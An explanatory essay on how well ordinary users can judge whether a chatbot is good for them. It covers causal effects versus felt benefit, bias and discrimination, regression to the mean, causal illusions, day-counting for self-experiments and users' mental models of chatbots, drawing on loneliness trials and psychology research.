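# How accurately ordinary users judge whether a chatbot is good for them

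## What is being judged, and how a judgment can be scored

A chatbot is a computer program that holds conversations in ordinary language. General-purpose assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT answer questions, draft text and explain things, while companion apps such as Replika offer a character to befriend. Most ChatGPT use is practical. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a classification of over 1.1 million conversations in which guidance, information and writing made up about three quarters of use, and relationships or personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. Users mostly decide for themselves whether the habit does them good, based on how the conversations feel and how life seems to go afterwards. Studies can test how accurate those judgments are, but the question has to be clarified first.

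Suppose a user says "it helps me". She could mean any of these:

- I enjoyed the conversation.
- I feel well now.
- I feel better than I did before.
- I am better off than I would have been without it.

Only the last item on the list is about an effect, meaning the difference between how a person fares with the chatbot and how the same person would have fared without it. A user could be right about everything else on the list and wrong about that. A pleasant hour with a chatbot may have replaced a phone call that would have done her more good. Feeling better than before is also weak evidence of an effect. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues (2024) followed people for a week and found that loneliness fell both among those who talked to a chatbot and in the control group, so someone in the control group could truthfully have said she felt less lonely on the last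 day than on the first. The difference between the groups estimates the effect. Measured after its daily session, the chatbot group was significantly less lonely than the control group on four of the seven days.

Economists who study job training have run into the same ambiguity. In *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2021) separate questions about customer satisfaction, which are about whether a service was any good, from questions about whether it helped, which require a comparison with what would have happened if the person had never taken part. A chatbot's perceived benefit is what a user says or believes it has done for her. That claim involves the same comparison, even if she hasn't thought of it that way.

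### Good in what sense, and who would know

"Better off" also needs a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry sorts accounts of what is good for a person into three families. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain in it. Desire theorists hold that it goes well when the person gets what she wants. Objective list theorists name goods, such as friendship and knowledge, that benefit people whether or not they enjoy or want them. A user has her strongest claim to special authority about her pleasure, since she is the one feeling it. Her authority about her desires is partial. She knows better than anyone that she wants to be understood, but she can want this without knowing whether anyone, or anything, understands her. Robert Nozick's thought experiment of the experience machine illustrates the problem. The machine gives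 its user the experience of writing a great novel while she writes nothing, and many people think she is missing out. Other people may know more than she does about her friendships and skills. Her friends may notice first that she has stopped calling, and a test will show whether she learned the algebra.

A user can misjudge even her own feelings. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Happiness* (2011), the philosopher Daniel Haybron points out that people judging how happy they are usually consider past weeks as well as the present moment, and they can misremember how they felt. They may also fail to notice moods such as anxiety while they are in them. He also describes someone in deep distress who keeps busy enough that most of her hours are pleasant, apart from bouts of tears when things go quiet. If happiness is a person's whole emotional condition and more than a run of pleasant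 moments, she isn't happy, though on most afternoons she might well say she was. Using a chatbot could plausibly keep someone busy in the same way.

Other writers extend the doubt to present experience. *The Experience and Meta-Awareness of Pleasure* distinguishes having a feeling from noticing it, and compares this to a reader who suddenly realizes that her mind wandered from the page some time ago. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, Eric Schwitzgebel argues that philosophers have the order of certainty almost exactly backward when they treat knowledge of one's own experience as secure and knowledge of the outside world as inferred from it.

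The reply is that nobody else is better placed to judge. A researcher cannot feel the user's anxiety and has to infer it from what the user says and does. Skidelsky, in *What can we learn from happiness surveys?*, agrees that people make mistakes about their own happiness but still thinks their reports are probably reliable in general. People who call themselves happy smile more, and Americans report more happiness in states where the hours of sunshine, commuting times and crime figures are better. Skidelsky also argues that anyone who defends the reports this way concedes that there is other evidence about happiness. That seems right, and it is a reason to want several kinds of measure.

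### The usual measures

A measured outcome is a state or behaviour that a study records. For loneliness, the standard instrument is the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) Loneliness Scale. It has 20 items, each answered from 1 (never) to 4 (often), so totals run from 20 to 80. *How (Not) to Measure Loneliness*, a review of the eight most common scales, found the UCLA scale in 64% of the studies in its database. The review also warns that two of the short versions have eight items each, but their items differ.

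The shortest common form has three questions, listed in full in *Health and wellbeing outcomes associated with loneliness for people with disability*: how often you feel that you lack companionship, how often you feel left out, and how often you feel isolated from others. Each answer is scored from 1 (hardly ever) to 3 (often). *Psychometric evaluation of the Perceived Stress Scale (PSS-10) in Ecuadorian adults* quotes a correlation of 0.82 between scores on this form and the full scale. That is good enough for a large survey, but totals only range from 3 to 9, so the form can miss small changes in one person. None of the questions is about chatbots or the causes of loneliness.

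Life satisfaction surveys typically ask people to rate their life as a whole from 0 to 10. These ratings are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Haybron argues that a person could reasonably be satisfied with a two or require a nine, and that her values need not determine which threshold she uses. A cancer patient may be more satisfied with his life than he was before the diagnosis, even though he thinks he is worse off. Trivial events, such as finding a coin, can also change the answer.

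Daily mood reports avoid some of this because they ask about less. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed asking people how happy they are hour by hour for several weeks and adding up the answers. Skidelsky doubted that anyone could do this on a large scale, and suspected that constant asking might itself be depressing. Zhao and colleagues managed a lighter version, sending their participants eleven short daily surveys about their emotional state, how many people they had dealt with, and how long they had spent socializing and working.

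Measuring mood can also miss emotional dependence, in which a user needs the chatbot to feel well and is distressed when it is unavailable. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving every morning and suffering if one goes without it. With a free and endless supply, an addict would get what she wanted every day, but hardly anyone would say she was better off for having started. Some studies therefore measure dependence separately. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which measured dependence with the ADS-9, a scale answered from 1 to 5. The trial also used one of the eight-item loneliness scales and a scale of problematic chatbot use.

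Other measures are counts of behaviour: people met, minutes spent socializing, meals eaten alone, and messages sent. Some are more objective than reports of mood, such as message counts, which software logs. But the number of people someone met this week usually comes from her memory, like everything else on the questionnaire.

### How a self-report can test a self-report

A user's loneliness score can be used to check her claim that the chatbot helps, even though both come from her, because they involve different judgments. "I often feel left out" describes a state, while "The chatbot makes me feel less left out" also makes a causal claim, which depends on how she would have felt without the chatbot. She may report her loneliness fairly accurately and still have no idea what is causing it, since loneliness changes slowly and much else is going on in her life.

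Random assignment lets researchers estimate how AI affects users without asking them to judge the effect themselves. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days (306 people) or one day (319). This made the two groups alike on average at the start, apart from chance differences, even in respects that nobody had thought to measure. Everyone then answered the same loneliness questions. If the groups' average answers differ by more than chance would explain, the difference is an effect of the longer abstention.

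Faulty self-reports distort comparisons between groups surprisingly little. Haybron likens them to bad thermometers, which may all give the wrong temperature and still show that Minnesota is colder than Florida. If everyone understates their loneliness by about the same amount, the difference between the groups stays about the same. That difference becomes unreliable if the assignment itself changes how people report. Participants know whether they have given up AI, and some will guess what the researchers hope to hear. Zhao and colleagues asked the control group to abstain for a day partly to reduce this problem.

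In the OpenAI and MIT trial, a person's loneliness at the start predicted most of her loneliness later. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimated in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* that each extra point of loneliness at the start went with an extra 0.90 of a point in the later weeks. Such large and stable differences between people can obscure a chatbot's effect, so researchers measure everyone before a study begins and adjust for where they started.

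A chatbot's effect on a user depends on what it is compared with. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial in which one group talked to Replika and the other played word games, for 21 days. A difference in loneliness between the groups would be evidence about whether Replika is better than word games, but not about whether it is better than phoning a sister. The trial is also useful because the researchers both measured participants' loneliness and asked what impact the daily task was having on them, which allows perceived benefit to be compared with measured outcome in the same people.

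Since scales differ, researchers usually convert effects into standard deviation (SD) units. One SD is roughly the typical distance between a person's score and the average. Zhao and colleagues found that loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group. On a 20-to-80 scale with an SD of 10 points, that would be one point. An effect of 0.1 SD is small and one of 0.8 SD is large. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in a group with a 0.1 SD advantage does better than 54% of the other group. With a 0.8 SD advantage, that rises to 79%. An average effect of 0.1 SD could mean either that everybody moved slightly or that one person in ten moved by a full SD and the rest didn't move.

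### Bias and discrimination

Users can misjudge a chatbot's effect on them in two separate ways. First, as a group, they may overestimate or underestimate how much it benefits them. Bias is the average gap between the benefit they perceive and the actual effect. Second, users the chatbot harms may praise it about as often as users it helps. Discrimination is how well users' judgments separate those who are helped from those who are harmed.

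An invented example shows how the two can differ. A chatbot helps 50 of its 100 users and harms the other 50. Among the users it helps, 80% say "it helps me", as do 60% of those it harms.

| | Say "it helps me" | Do not say so | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmed | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Of 100 users, 70 say the chatbot helps them, but it helps only 50, so the bias is 20 percentage points in the chatbot's favour. Of the 70 who say it helps, 40 (57%) are right. Their answers identify helped users only slightly better than picking at random, which would be right 50% of the time.

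Psychologists measure discrimination with d′ ("d prime"), a score from signal detection theory. It is based on a model in which each user has an inner sense of being helped and says "it helps me" when that sense passes a threshold. The strength of this sense follows a bell curve among harmed users and the same curve, shifted upward, among helped users. The size of the shift, in standard deviations, is d′. If 80% of helped users and 60% of harmed users say "it helps me," those percentages correspond to 0.84 and 0.25 on a standard bell curve, so d′ is about 0.59. If d′ were zero, users' opinions would carry no information about who was helped. At 0.59 the two curves still overlap heavily. If one helped and one harmed user are chosen at random, the helped user has the stronger sense of benefit about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

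Now let all 100 become warier, so that 50% of the helped and 28% of the harmed say it helps. Only 39 people say so, and the bias swings to 11 points against the chatbot, but d′ is still 0.59. Or go back to the original percentages and change the population, so that the chatbot helps 90 users and harms 10. Then 78 people say it helps and 92% of them are right. They look like fine judges, yet d′ hasn't moved, and six of the ten people whom the chatbot harms are among its supporters. The share of satisfied users who are right therefore says little by itself about how well anyone can tell. (Trust calibration, the match between how much people trust an answer and how likely it is to be right, is something else again, and researchers can score it wherever an answer key exists.)

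### The effect nobody can observe

The example stipulates whom the chatbot helped, but in real life we can't observe this. *Problem of causal inference* gives the case of Joyce, a patient who has the standard treatment and lives four more years. With the new surgery, she would have died after one, but nobody will ever know that. Each person has two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without, and the treatment's effect on that person is the difference between them. Only one of the two ever happens. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Average effects are easier to estimate, because a randomized control group can stand in for the missing outcomes of the treated group as a whole.

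A person could serve as her own control by alternating months on and off the chatbot, but only if each month's effect ended with the month. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, however, people who had abstained for fourteen days were still less lonely than the others two weeks after the abstention ended.

If researchers ran a trial on the 100 invented users, and the benefits and harms were equal in size, the average effect would be zero, the same as for a chatbot that had no effect on anyone. Comparing that average with the 70 users who say the chatbot helps them would reveal a bias, but researchers could not calculate d′ from it. Most studies of chatbots have the same limitation and can test users' accuracy only for groups.

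Estimating effects for more narrowly defined groups gets somewhat closer to the effect on each individual. The best worked example comes from an American experiment on the Job Training Partnership Act, a programme for disadvantaged workers, which randomly chose which of 20,601 applicants could enrol. A later survey asked participants whether the programme had helped them get a job or do better at one. Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2006), in *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, compared the answers with effects that varied from person to person, which they estimated in two ways. First, they computed the experimental effect separately for people of different ages, schooling, work histories and so on. Second, they assumed that training leaves people's earnings ranking unchanged, so that a participant at the 30th percentile of earnings can be compared with the control-group member at the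 30th percentile.

Under both methods, the estimated effects had little relation to participants' answers. Well over half the participants in each of four demographic groups said the programme had helped, but on the ranking assumption it had improved employment for a few percent at most. Young men had the worst estimated effects on all eight measures of work and pay, yet were the second most likely group to answer favourably. How people were doing afterwards and how much their earnings had risen since before the programme did predict their answers. Participants seem to have relied on two of the user's four claims, "I am doing well" and "I am doing better than before", instead of making the comparison the question asked for. The 2021 book by Smith and colleagues added two more experiments. One again showed essentially no relation. The other, a Connecticut welfare programme, showed a modest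 positive relation, which the three economists attributed to a differently worded question.

In their defence, participants may have been counting things that earnings leave out, such as confidence or the company of a class, and chatbot users may likewise count things that a loneliness score leaves out. The method can also make perfectly accurate answers look inaccurate. Suppose a tenth of one group gain $1,000 each, a fifth of another gain $400 each, and nobody else gains anything. The average effect is higher in the first group ($100 against $80), even though a smaller share of its members benefited. Smith and colleagues had to assume that their data did not follow this pattern.

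Medical statisticians face a similar task when scoring a model that predicts which patients will benefit from a drug, and they too assess discrimination separately from average error, as in *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (2022). One technique pairs a treated patient with an untreated patient for whom the model predicts similar benefit, and counts the difference in their outcomes as the pair's observed benefit. This technique also needs a prediction for the untreated patient. The job-training survey could not have supplied one, since it put its question only to people assigned to the programme. People in a control group cannot say whether something they never received has helped them, but they can be asked beforehand whether they expect it to.

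## Why judging a chatbot by results is hard

A user who judges a chatbot by results takes four steps, usually without thinking of them as steps. She notices how she feels, compares that with how she remembers feeling earlier, credits or blames the chatbot for the difference, and then keeps using it or stops.

Users can often judge a chatbot well by its results. When someone pastes a broken spreadsheet formula into a chatbot and the corrected version clears the error, she can tell that the chatbot helped. The effect is fast and large, she has seen it dozens of times, and nothing else could have repaired the formula. It is harder to tell whether the chatbot helped if she started talking to it in the evenings in March, after a breakup, and is less lonely by June. If the chatbot had an effect, it built up over months and may have been small. She also has only that one spring to judge from, and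 during it she changed jobs and the breakup became more distant.

### Kind and wicked learning environments

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, call situations like the spreadsheet one "kind" because feedback is accurate and plentiful, and links outcomes directly to the actions that produced them. In a "wicked" environment, feedback is poor, misleading or missing. Their example is an early twentieth-century New York physician who was famous for diagnosing typhoid fever in its early stages by feeling patients' tongues. His diagnoses always proved correct because his hands carried the disease from one patient to the next.

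Hogarth and colleagues test whether a learning environment is wicked by comparing the cases a person learns from with the cases she wants to judge. A manager who hires only applicants with high test scores never finds out how the others would have performed. If he also gives the people he hires excellent mentors, he will credit the test with some of the mentors' effect. Someone who uses a chatbot almost every evening has a similar problem. She wants to know how evenings with the chatbot differ from evenings without it, but she has hardly any of the second kind. Hogarth and colleagues point out that more experience might not fix systematic gaps like this one, since more evenings with the chatbot don't show her what evenings without it are like.

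Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, created both kinds of environment with current AI. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant, which always argued for the right answer with some people and always for the wrong answer with others. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. When they didn't see the correct answers, the helpful assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, which the researchers treat as no real difference. The questions were hard (people got 47% right in a pretest, when guessing would give 50%), so participants had little knowledge of their own to help them notice bad advice. A user wondering whether a chatbot has made her less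 lonely is in a similar position, and she won't be shown the correct answer afterward.

Economists classify products in a similar way. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, whose quality a buyer can check before paying, from experience goods, whose quality a buyer discovers by using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* gives clothes and wine as examples. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality a buyer cannot judge even after use. Car repair is the standard example. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, imagine a mechanic who replaces the whole engine of a car that needs only an adjustment to the motor. The customer can observe only that the problem has gone. They also cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of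 seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Doctors' families may be healthier, but one would also expect this gap if ordinary patients cannot tell a necessary operation from an unnecessary one, even after recovering from it.

A chatbot is an experience good in some respects and a credence good in others. A user finds out within minutes whether it writes clearly and is pleasant to talk to. She does not find out whether it has made her less lonely than she would otherwise have been, and it is easy to take the first for evidence of the second. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants preferred advice from an AI to advice from a person, but their decisions about donating money did not differ from those of people who had received no advice at all. (The advice may still have been worth having, since a person can reach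 the same decision for better reasons.)

A mechanic knows which repair the car needed, and the economics of credence goods is mostly about how to keep such sellers honest. A chatbot company, however, may know as little as its users about whether the chatbot is good for them. It can see how long someone talks to the chatbot, but not how she would have fared without it.

### Comparing now with then

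People tend to look for help when they feel worse than usual, and feeling worse than usual tends to pass. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it can make a harmful chatbot look helpful.

Suppose a user's loneliness varies around her usual level, she starts talking to a chatbot when it is 1.5 SD above that level, and her scores at the start and a month later correlate 0.6. Without any help, her expected score after a month is 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 SD above her usual level, an improvement of 0.6 SD. If the chatbot raises her loneliness by 0.1 SD, her expected score is 1.0 SD above her usual level, which is still 0.5 SD better than when she started. The chatbot would have to raise her loneliness by more than 0.6 SD before she could expect to feel worse than she did at the start.

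Under the same assumptions, a before-and-after comparison reveals little about who is helped. If scores a month later follow a bell curve around the expected value, their SD is 0.8. Among people who start at 1.5 and whom the chatbot harms by 0.1 SD, about 73% will be less lonely than when they started. Among those it helps by 0.1 SD, about 81% will be. If everyone who has improved says "it helps me", nearly three quarters of the people the chatbot harms will endorse it, and d′, the measure of discrimination, is only 0.25.

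This assumes she remembers her earlier state correctly. If she recalls March as 0.3 SD worse than it was, her apparent improvement grows from 0.5 to 0.8 SD. A person who sees herself as recovering has some reason to remember a low starting point. Someone who has forgotten how bad things were will underestimate her improvement and may give up on a chatbot that was helping.

Psychotherapists and their clients have the same difficulty. Clinical psychologists have listed 26 reasons why a useless or even harmful therapy can seem to work, in three groups. In the first, people see a change that hasn't happened. In the second, the client has changed, but because of something outside the therapy, such as regression to the mean. In the third, the client has changed because of features that almost any treatment would share. For example, a chatbot user who spends half an hour every evening putting her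 worries into words might benefit from the habit and credit the chatbot, when a notebook might have worked as well.

### Crediting the chatbot

Even a person with a perfect memory has to work out what caused the change. In *Illusions of causality*, Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015) review twenty years of their experiments on how people do this when the supposed cause has no effect. In a typical experiment, participants imagine that they are doctors and see the records of about 40 to 50 fictitious patients, one at a time. Each record shows whether the patient took a drug and whether the patient recovered. At the end, participants rate the drug from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective).

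The right way to judge whether a drug helps patients recover is to compare the share who recover with it to the share who recover without it. Psychologists write the first share minus the second as Δp. An invented month of lonely evenings illustrates the same calculation for a chatbot.

| | Loneliness eased by bedtime | Did not ease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the chatbot | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Did not use it | 4 | 1 | 5 |

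Loneliness eased on 20 of the 25 evenings with the chatbot (80%) and on 4 of the 5 without it (80%), so Δp is zero. But this user has 20 memories of opening the chatbot and feeling better, and people give special weight to such coincidences. Matute and colleagues report that participants credit a useless drug more when recovery is common (say, 75% of patients instead of 25%) and when more patients take it. Both conditions are met when someone opens a chatbot on most bad evenings and the feeling usually passes by bedtime.

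The comparison is also fragile, because a different outcome on just one evening in the table would change the result. If loneliness had eased on all five evenings without the chatbot, Δp would be −0.2 and the chatbot would look harmful. If it had eased on only three, Δp would be +0.2 and the chatbot would look helpful.

Frequent use of something and the belief that it works can strengthen each other. In one experiment, participants decided which patients should get a new drug, which in fact did nothing. The drug always had side effects for one group of participants and none for the other. Participants whose drug had no side effects gave it more often, saw fewer untreated patients recover, and believed more strongly that it worked. Chatbots are available at any hour and often free, so users have little reason to go without one for an evening and see what happens. In the researchers' computer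 simulation, a simple learning model eventually learned that the drug was useless, but experiments with 100 trials have still found the illusion in people.

Depressed people do better at such tasks. Matute and colleagues attribute at least part of this advantage to depressed participants acting less often, which lets them see more of what happens when they do nothing. A depressed person who talks to a companion chatbot every night would lose that part of the advantage, and so may be no better than other users at judging whether it helps.

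When experimenters told participants to find out whether their actions had any effect, and to act on only about half of the occasions, participants recognized that they had no control. Someone could test a chatbot in the same way by going without it some of the time. Teaching people to reason this way has had more modest results, as the title of *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* suggests. The illusion also has benefits. *Reducing the causal illusion* links it to less anxiety, fewer depressive symptoms, and protection from learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because nothing they do seems to matter. Someone who wrongly believes that something helps her may be better off for believing it, at least for a while.

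These experiments show that people can see a benefit where none exists, but they are limited as evidence about chatbots because they mostly test causes that do nothing. A chatbot may have real effects, and people's causal intuitions are often fairly accurate when a treatment does work.

Users may also misplace credit because they underestimate how quickly they recover emotionally on their own. Wilson and Gilbert (2005), in *Affective Forecasting*, describe a "psychological immune system", a set of mostly unconscious defences that help people get over bad events. After a breakup, for instance, the former partner gradually comes to seem less suitable. People don't notice these defences, so they recover faster than they expect. Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, demonstrated this in six studies. In one experiment, people who failed to get a desirable job were less upset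 ten minutes later if a single capricious interviewer had turned them down than if a whole team had, because a lone interviewer is easier to dismiss. Participants had not foreseen this difference.

People who recover faster than they expected will look for an explanation, and Wilson and Gilbert report that they sometimes credit a powerful and benevolent outside agent. In their example, an employee is transferred to an undesirable place, finds himself surprisingly happy there, and thanks God. A chatbot that someone used every evening while recovering seems at least as likely to get the credit, though the research Wilson and Gilbert review predates chatbots.

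### How many days it takes to tell

Suppose the user keeps records, which most people don't. She rates her loneliness every evening and alternates days with and without the chatbot. How long will it take her to find out whether the chatbot makes a difference?

Let d be the chatbot's effect on a day's score, divided by the SD of her own daily scores. If she collects n days of each kind, chance alone makes the difference between the two averages vary with an SD of √(2/n). By the usual convention she accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, so she believes in an effect only if the difference is at least 1.96 times that SD. She also wants an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is really there, which adds another 0.84. The effect therefore has to equal 2.8 × √(2/n), and solving for n gives

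n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d².

| Effect on a day's score | Days of each kind | Length of the whole experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 SD | 16 | about a month |
| 0.5 SD | 63 | about four months |
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 | more than eight years |

Halving the effect quadruples the time. By the end of eight years she would have a different life and almost certainly a different chatbot.

The SD here is the standard deviation of one person's scores from day to day. Zhao and colleagues found an effect of 0.10 SD when people gave up AI for a fortnight, but their SD measures differences between people. If this user's scores vary half as much from day to day as scores vary between people, the same change would be 0.2 SD on her own scale. She would then need about 390 days of each kind, still more than two years in all.

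Bad days also come in runs, which matters if she tests the chatbot as most people would, by using it for some months and then giving it up for some months. Suppose each day's score correlates 0.3 with the previous day's, 0.09 with the day before that, and so on. To detect an effect of 0.5 SD, she would then need about 117 days with the chatbot and 117 without it, instead of 63 of each, because a day that resembles its neighbours adds less information.

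If she strictly alternates days with and without the chatbot, the resemblance between neighboring days helps her, because each chatbot day has a similar day beside it for comparison. The number she needs then drops to about 34. But if half of each day's effect carries over into the next day, the difference between the two kinds of day shrinks by half and she needs four times as many. And if the chatbot harms her by slowly wearing away her friendships, alternating days will hardly reveal it, because her friendships barely change from one day to the next.

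### Carrying on or stopping

To decide whether to give up the chatbot, a user has to predict how she would feel without it. People do part of this well. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) points out that someone who has never been offered her dream job still knows she would be ecstatic to get it. People are worse at predicting how strong a feeling will be and how long it will last. They usually overestimate both, which Wilson and Gilbert call the impact bias. In one study, college students expected that being assigned to a desirable or an undesirable dormitory would greatly affect how happy they were a year later, but the two groups turned out to be almost equally happy.

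This is partly because people think about the event and forget everything else that will be going on. Football fans expect a big win to make them happy, but they don't consider the work deadline or the car that needs fixing. When researchers asked fans to think carefully about such things first, the fans predicted less extreme feelings. Similarly, a user who imagines life without her chatbot may picture only the missing conversations, and so keep using it even though she would hardly miss it.

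Users could also underestimate how much they will want to use a chatbot after quitting. Wilson and Gilbert mention heroin addicts who, having just injected, underestimate how much they will crave the drug later. Similarly, someone who decides to quit right after a long, satisfying conversation may be surprised by how much she wants another one the next night. Misjudging what stopping would be like would not mean that users also misjudge how much a chatbot relieves their loneliness, which researchers have tested separately.

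Being able to reverse a decision may also make its results harder to judge. People tend to end up happier with a sweater if they cannot return it, because they have more reason to make the best of it. Someone who quits a chatbot can easily go back, so she may adjust less to being without it and mistake her lingering regret for evidence that she needed it.

Once a user has decided whether a chatbot is good for her, she stops collecting the evidence that could change her mind. Hogarth and colleagues describe the "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid whatever went badly the first time and so never learn whether it would have gone better later. Someone who tries a chatbot on an awful evening, feels no better and deletes it will not discover that it would have helped her on most other evenings. Daily users have the opposite problem, because they never spend an evening without the chatbot.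 They also tend to compare notes with other people who kept using it. Hogarth and colleagues describe the same survivorship bias in people who overrate new businesses because they no longer see the ones that failed.

### What simple rules catch

None of this makes judging by results worthless. The 5% level is a convention for scientists, who want to avoid announcing effects that don't exist. A user only has to choose, and could simply go with whichever kind of day had the better average. After 14 days of each kind, if the days are independent and nothing carries over, she would choose correctly more than 99% of the time when the true effect is 1 SD, about 91% of the time when it is 0.5, and about 60% of the time when it is 0.1. Her mistakes would mostly involve small effects, where the wrong choice costs her little. (For a whole population, a cost of 0.1 SD each might still be worth worrying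 about.)

Users can notice large harms even without comparing days. If a chatbot made the people who start at 1.5 SD above their usual loneliness lonelier by another 1.5 SD within the month, about 87% would feel worse than when they began, so most would quit if they followed the rule "stop if I feel worse". The rule would also cause some false alarms, since about 23% would feel worse with a chatbot that had no effect.

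The rule works much less well for large harms that build slowly. If loneliness rises by 1 SD over a year, the increase averages less than 0.02 SD a week. A user who compares this week with a month ago has to detect a change of about 0.08 SD among daily swings many times that size. By the time the total increase is large, she may not remember well how she felt a year ago.

Hogarth and colleagues note that simple rules can succeed when the information people use is correlated with what they are trying to predict. A user might do better to watch for things she can count than to ask herself how she feels. If she has turned down three invitations this month to stay in and talk to the chatbot, she has a reason to look more closely, and she can notice this without remembering last year's mood. It doesn't prove that the chatbot is harming her, because a person who is becoming depressed for other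 reasons also turns down invitations.

Her friends may also notice that she has seemed more withdrawn or more cheerful since the spring, and their memory of how she was before doesn't depend on how she feels today. Matute and colleagues recommend letting neutral observers help judge causes in which a person has a stake, but their own experiments suggest that neutrality is not enough. When one participant chose which patients to treat and another only watched the same sequence of treatments and recoveries, both developed about the same illusion. A friend who hears about the chatbot only from the user, and mostly about the good evenings, is in a similar position to the participant who watched. Friends are more useful when they have noticed things she hasn't, such as how often she used to call.

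A user can get some idea of how she would have felt without the chatbot by comparing herself with others. If two friends went through breakups the same spring and also felt better by June without ever using a chatbot, she has reason to doubt that the chatbot made the difference. Matute and colleagues suggest showing people cases like this, in which someone recovers without the treatment. But two friends are a very small control group, and they may have needed a chatbot less than she did.

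## What users think a chatbot is

When people can't tell whether a chatbot has helped them, they rely on what they already believe about it. A user who doesn't know whether three months of evening conversations made her less lonely still has some idea of what she was talking to, and that idea affects what she counts as help. Researchers call this idea a mental model, meaning a person's working picture of what a chatbot is, how it works and what it is trying to do.

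Few people can readily put into words what they think a chatbot is, so researchers ask them to draw one, offer a metaphor for it, or rate whether it can remember things or feel tired. These methods may not measure the same thing. The workshop *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) listed as an open question whether researchers can meaningfully compare such results across studies.

### Tools, search engines and friends

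In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked roughly 1,000 Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like ..." between May 2023 and August 2024, with four months missing. The samples matched the US population in gender, ethnicity, education and age. The researchers sorted the 11,790 usable metaphors into 20 groups.

| Metaphor | Share of answers | Trend over the period |
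|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | no clear trend |
| Brain | 10% | no clear trend |
| Search engine | 9% | falling |
| Assistant | 8% | rising |
| Computer | 7% | falling |
| Teacher | 3% | rising |
| Friend | 2% | rising |
| God | 1% | rising |
| Thief | 0.5% | no clear trend |

Cheng and colleagues also used a language model to score each metaphor for human-likeness, by comparing how well "he" or "she" fits in place of "AI" with how well "it" does. Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and warmth scores rose by 41%, while competence scores fell by 8%. This method counts "AI is a teacher" as human-like because "He is a teacher" is a likelier sentence than "It is a teacher". But someone who compares AI to a professor because it always has the answer may think it knows a lot without thinking it has a mind.

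The question was also about AI in general, so some of the metaphors probably describe science-fiction robots rather than chatbots. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults that February, 29% named chatbots as the first technology that AI brings to mind, and 8% named robots or science fiction.

Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a tool will judge it by whether the letter got written or the formula worked. She has no more reason to ask how it affects her friendships than she would with a calculator. In most conversations she is using it as a tool, but practical use can have social effects too. When Zhao and colleagues had regular ChatGPT users give up AI, the users became less lonely, even though they had not been chosen for having chatbot companions.

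People can also start out using a chatbot as a tool and come to see it as a friend or partner. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) describes interviews with 13 people who had AI partners, none of whom had set out to find one. Some had first approached the chatbot as "an interesting tool". The interviews can't show how often this happens, because all 13 people ended up in relationships. However, trials lasting weeks can track whether users move from seeing a chatbot as a tool towards seeing it as a friend.

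### A mind that cares

In the best-known study of whether people think chatbots are conscious, published in 2024, the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming surveyed 300 US adults. According to the University of Waterloo, where Colombatto teaches, two-thirds attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, and heavier users were more likely to do so. Colombatto said in Imprint's *Tool or conscious entity?* that they had expected the opposite.

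Colombatto told Imprint that the two-thirds figure includes people who attribute a little consciousness to ChatGPT as well as people who think it is as conscious as a human. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes the same participants as willing to attribute "some possibility" of consciousness, which is much weaker than believing that ChatGPT has feelings.

Later ratings suggest that most people believe chatbots can think but feel little. In November 2024, Chen, Kim and colleagues asked 470 US adults without AI expertise to rate chatbots on 40 mental capacities, using seven-point scales, for *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025). The average rating was 4.60 for cognitive capacities, such as reasoning, and 1.75 for capacities the researchers called emotional, which included self-awareness and having intentions. In August 2025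 they asked 604 new participants ten of the same questions. On those items, cognitive ratings had fallen from 5.58 to 5.22 and emotional ratings had hardly changed. Cheng and colleagues had found that human-like metaphors for chatbots became more common up to August 2024. Belief in chatbot minds doesn't seem to have kept growing since then, although the two studies used quite different methods.

In the survey reported in *Digital Companionship* (2025), users of the companion app Replika rated their chatbot's sentience 1.1 SD higher than ChatGPT users rated theirs. Their emotional trust in it was 1.2 SD higher, but their trust in AI generally was only 0.36 SD higher. People who already believed that chatbots have minds may have been more likely to choose Replika.

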